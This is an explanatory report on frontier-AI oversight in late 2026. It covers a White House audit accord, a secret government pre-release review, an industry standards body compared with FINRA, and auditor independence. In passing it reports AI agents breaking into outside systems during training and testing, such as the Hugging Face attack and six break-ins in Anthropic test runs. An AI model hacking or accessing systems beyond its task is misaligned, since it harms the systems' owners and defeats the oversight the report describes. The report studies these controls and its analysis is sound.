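On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement in which the companies promised to let outside auditors check their safety controls. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives the agreement's full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

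### What the six companies promised

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls;
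4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer applies to the break-ins of 2026 better than California's law does. It covers training, and under it companies are expected to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, but a company whose agents repeated it would plainly break this promise.

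Outsiders might never learn what the auditor finds, because the findings go to the board committee and the accord does not require the company to share them with anyone else or publish a summary. The committee's members may be independent of the managers, but they owe their duties to the company, so they have good reasons both to get an embarrassing failure fixed and to keep quiet about it. In a financial audit, a board committee also hears the auditor's detailed complaints in private, but investors get a signed opinion on whether the accounts are fair, which has no equivalent in the accord.

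Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, joined the accord, and its auditor found that the filter behind the 98% figure failed on unfamiliar requests. The auditor would tell the committee, which would tell the engineers to improve the filter. Larkspur would have kept all four promises without correcting its system card. After the audit, it would have more trouble defending the figure as an honest mistake, but only if somebody else learned what the auditor had found.

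The accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The weakest promise, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, is that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date.

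These steps are in an odd order, because the auditor arrives a month before the company needs to have the standards an auditor would check. Each company writes its own standards, and the audit itself has no deadline. The timetable is the only item the companies have promised to announce, and it will describe their plans rather than the results of any check.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and does not specify what an auditor must test. General law might help a little. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a company's announcement that it had hired an independent auditor as deceptive if the auditor turned out to be a subsidiary. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he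 listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to using independent evaluators before the accord promised outside assessment, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found in July that the safety frameworks of five companies, all of which later signed the accord, sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". If the accord leads to such audits, that will be a change even at the companies with the best records.

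On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, also joined a looser agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call goes further than the accord in one respect, because a shared alert would take news of an incident outside the company.

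On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles, which technology executives helped write. One principle is that developers and the businesses using their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

### The government's confidential review

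Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, gives the US government a separate way to examine models before their release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a review in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. Participation is officially voluntary.

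In practice, companies may not have felt free to refuse. That same month, TechCentral reported that the commerce secretary had put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, and that Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide. They returned after 19 days, by De Mooy's count. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would hurt them more than cooperating.

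The government's review could provide stronger verification than the accord because the developer neither chooses nor pays the reviewers. But the public learns almost nothing from it. The White House told a handful of companies at a meeting that it would not publish its framework for the reviews, Semafor reported, and companies outside that meeting may not volunteer because they know so little about it. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop issuing public reports on models. If a company advertised that its model had passed the review, readers could not find out what would make a model fail.

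The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a hacker could learn from them. De Mooy accepts this, but points out that US export rules have long combined public thresholds with classified methods of assessment. A company selling encryption could look up the key length that brought its product under the rules. The government could similarly publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. It could also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, which would be of very little use to an attacker.

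Government testers are independent of the companies but may not be independent of politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If it found a serious problem at a company that had signed Trump's accord, the White House might prefer not to publicize the problem, and such a decision would be hard to detect because the reviews are secret.

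### From Hassabis's proposal to the companies' own authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and is now its chair, proposed a new body to test frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund the body, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, wherever it was developed, would have to pass them before release in the United States.

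Other company leaders also wanted government to have a role, but in a different form. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a release immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States.

According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order for it, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards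 body* (2026).

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources.

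Those people gave the authority four tasks, according to 李:

- supporting tests by third parties before companies release a model;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accrediting auditors.

The third task could make companies' vaguer promises easier to check. The incident rules could also cover break-ins that the state laws miss. The plan's value for accountability depends heavily on whether the public would see any incident reports, which the published accounts do not establish. The working group was still debating whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources.

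The authority would decide which models count as frontier models, but Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in its first round of assessments. Hassabis's July plan would eventually have covered every frontier model, because the government could have barred any model that failed from the American market. Without that power, the authority can assess only the companies that agree to take part.

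### How FINRA differs

Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies based their plan on FINRA, and that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA took over the job in 2007 and has considerable legal power even though it is private.

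| | Planned AI authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part? | Membership rules undecided, with no legal duty to join | By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public |
| Who supervises it? | No government body | The SEC, which approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties |
| Who pays for it? | Probably the AI industry | Its member firms |
| What can the public look up? | Undecided | The record of each broker and firm |
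| What can it do to an offender? | Unknown | Fine it, suspend it or expel it from the industry |

The most important difference is the effect of losing membership. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public, because federal law requires membership, but an AI company that left the authority could keep selling its models. The chemical industry's association could also expel members, but it never expelled one for ignoring its codes. FINRA can act more freely because Congress authorized it to discipline its members and the SEC supervises that discipline.

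FINRA also runs BrokerCheck, a free public registry where anyone can look up a broker's past employers, customer complaints and disciplinary actions. Firms and brokers supply much of this information, but regulators file their own disciplinary reports, and FINRA can punish a firm that files late or leaves something out. Federal law requires FINRA to provide the registry, so its members can't vote to close it.

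In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used the registry's records to show that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. Customers can therefore avoid a good deal of risk by checking the registry, but only if they know it exists.

Brokers can also get complaints removed from it. A broker asks arbitrators to recommend removal, usually by arguing that the complaint was false, mistaken or about someone else, and a court then confirms their decision. This is fair to a wrongly accused broker. But many customers have settled before the hearing and gain nothing by attending, so arbitrators have often heard only the broker's side.

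Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, studied thousands of these requests and found that most succeeded. Brokers who had won a removal were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to face new misconduct findings or complaints. If arbitrators had removed only baseless complaints, those brokers would probably have behaved much like everyone else. Part of the gap may reflect their type of business, since a broker who sells complicated products to many customers will attract more complaints of every kind. Still, the deleted records apparently contained information that customers could have used. In 2023 FINRA tightened the process by requiring a unanimous panel of three specially qualified arbitrators in many cases and letting state regulators take part.

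An AI authority that kept a public list of incidents would face similar requests. A company might argue that its agent had only visited a public website, or that the supposed victim had misread its own logs. The volunteers who ran DseWiki would have to answer OpenAI's lawyers, and might reasonably decide not to spend their time on it. The authority would need a rule requiring someone other than the supposed victim to argue against the company.

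### What an outside assessor needs

The accord and the planned authority both rely on outside assessors, whose findings add little if they see only what the company shows them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that publication alone can't establish whether a company's safety claims are true, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. An announcement that a company has "hired an external auditor" could refer to any of these levels.

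Amodei has proposed legislation that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An evaluator who can read internal messages and talk to engineers may learn about a problem that the company's report omits. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, enough to run some tests, but an auditor of the company's controls would also need to know how staff respond when an alarm goes off at night. Evaluators who stay for years may come to think like the company's employees, so rotating them would help.

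An auditor needs complete records, its own AI tools to search them and enough computing power to run those tools. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Nobody can read that many by hand in a few weeks. An auditor who borrowed the company's search tool would probably miss whatever the company missed.

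Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, which creates a conflict of interest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people remeasure some readings. Auditors in this group reported far more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

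The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Remeasuring would also be harder in AI audits, because a second auditor would need the same access to the same company. But the planned authority could easily copy the central fund and the random assignment. Accrediting auditors, one of its reported tasks, would exclude incompetent ones, but companies could still pick the most lenient accredited firm.

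The authority might also create new conflicts of interest. 李 reports that the candidates for science adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some candidates had not been approached, and it was unclear who was still under consideration. Both Barnes and Christiano were presumably considered for their expertise. If Barnes took the job while still running METR, the authority would need someone else to decide whether to accredit METR.

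Companies have had the power to edit or block several of METR's reports, and the accord leaves such terms to each contract. An auditor should be able to announce, without the company's permission, what it examined, what the company refused to show it and whether it agrees with the company's conclusions. It doesn't need to publish everything it reads, and the company could keep a narrow right to remove trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses.

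Auditors have made a related complaint. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment, and both authors would benefit from rules that favour established auditors. But they are right about the incentive, because a company that must hire an auditor but does not have to publish the findings has little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

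### Arguments over self-regulation

Supporters can point to the accord's speed, since the six companies are due to hire auditors about three months after signing it and a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. Congress is at an impasse, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, so for most of the country the realistic alternative may be no audits. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and the signatories accept in its text that legislators may later turn the four layers into law.

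The companies also have most of the expertise, and they can change their controls faster than legislators can change a law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. The companies' expertise and speed are better arguments for the controls than for the secrecy. A company may know best how to monitor its agents, but it doesn't need special expertise to publish the auditor's conclusion.

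Critics disagree about whether the planned authority would be too powerful or too weak. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and asked whose interests the rules would protect. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman and a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. Fladgate reports that he warned the requests could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

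Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has the opposite worry. He told TechCentral that with voluntary compliance, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He pointed to the history of international standards bodies for banking and money laundering, which worked because countries that ignored them faced real consequences.

Both criticisms could be correct. If hospitals and banks began to buy only models that the authority had certified, a small developer of open models would have to pay for tests that three of its largest competitors had designed, or lose those customers. A founding member that hid an incident, however, might face only a private rebuke. FINRA's critics have some of the same concerns about brokers, but they can take those concerns to the SEC, which can reject a rule that burdens competition unnecessarily.

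Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. Amodei does not think voluntary promises are enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed the White House accord but argued that even one company breaking its commitments could endanger the public.
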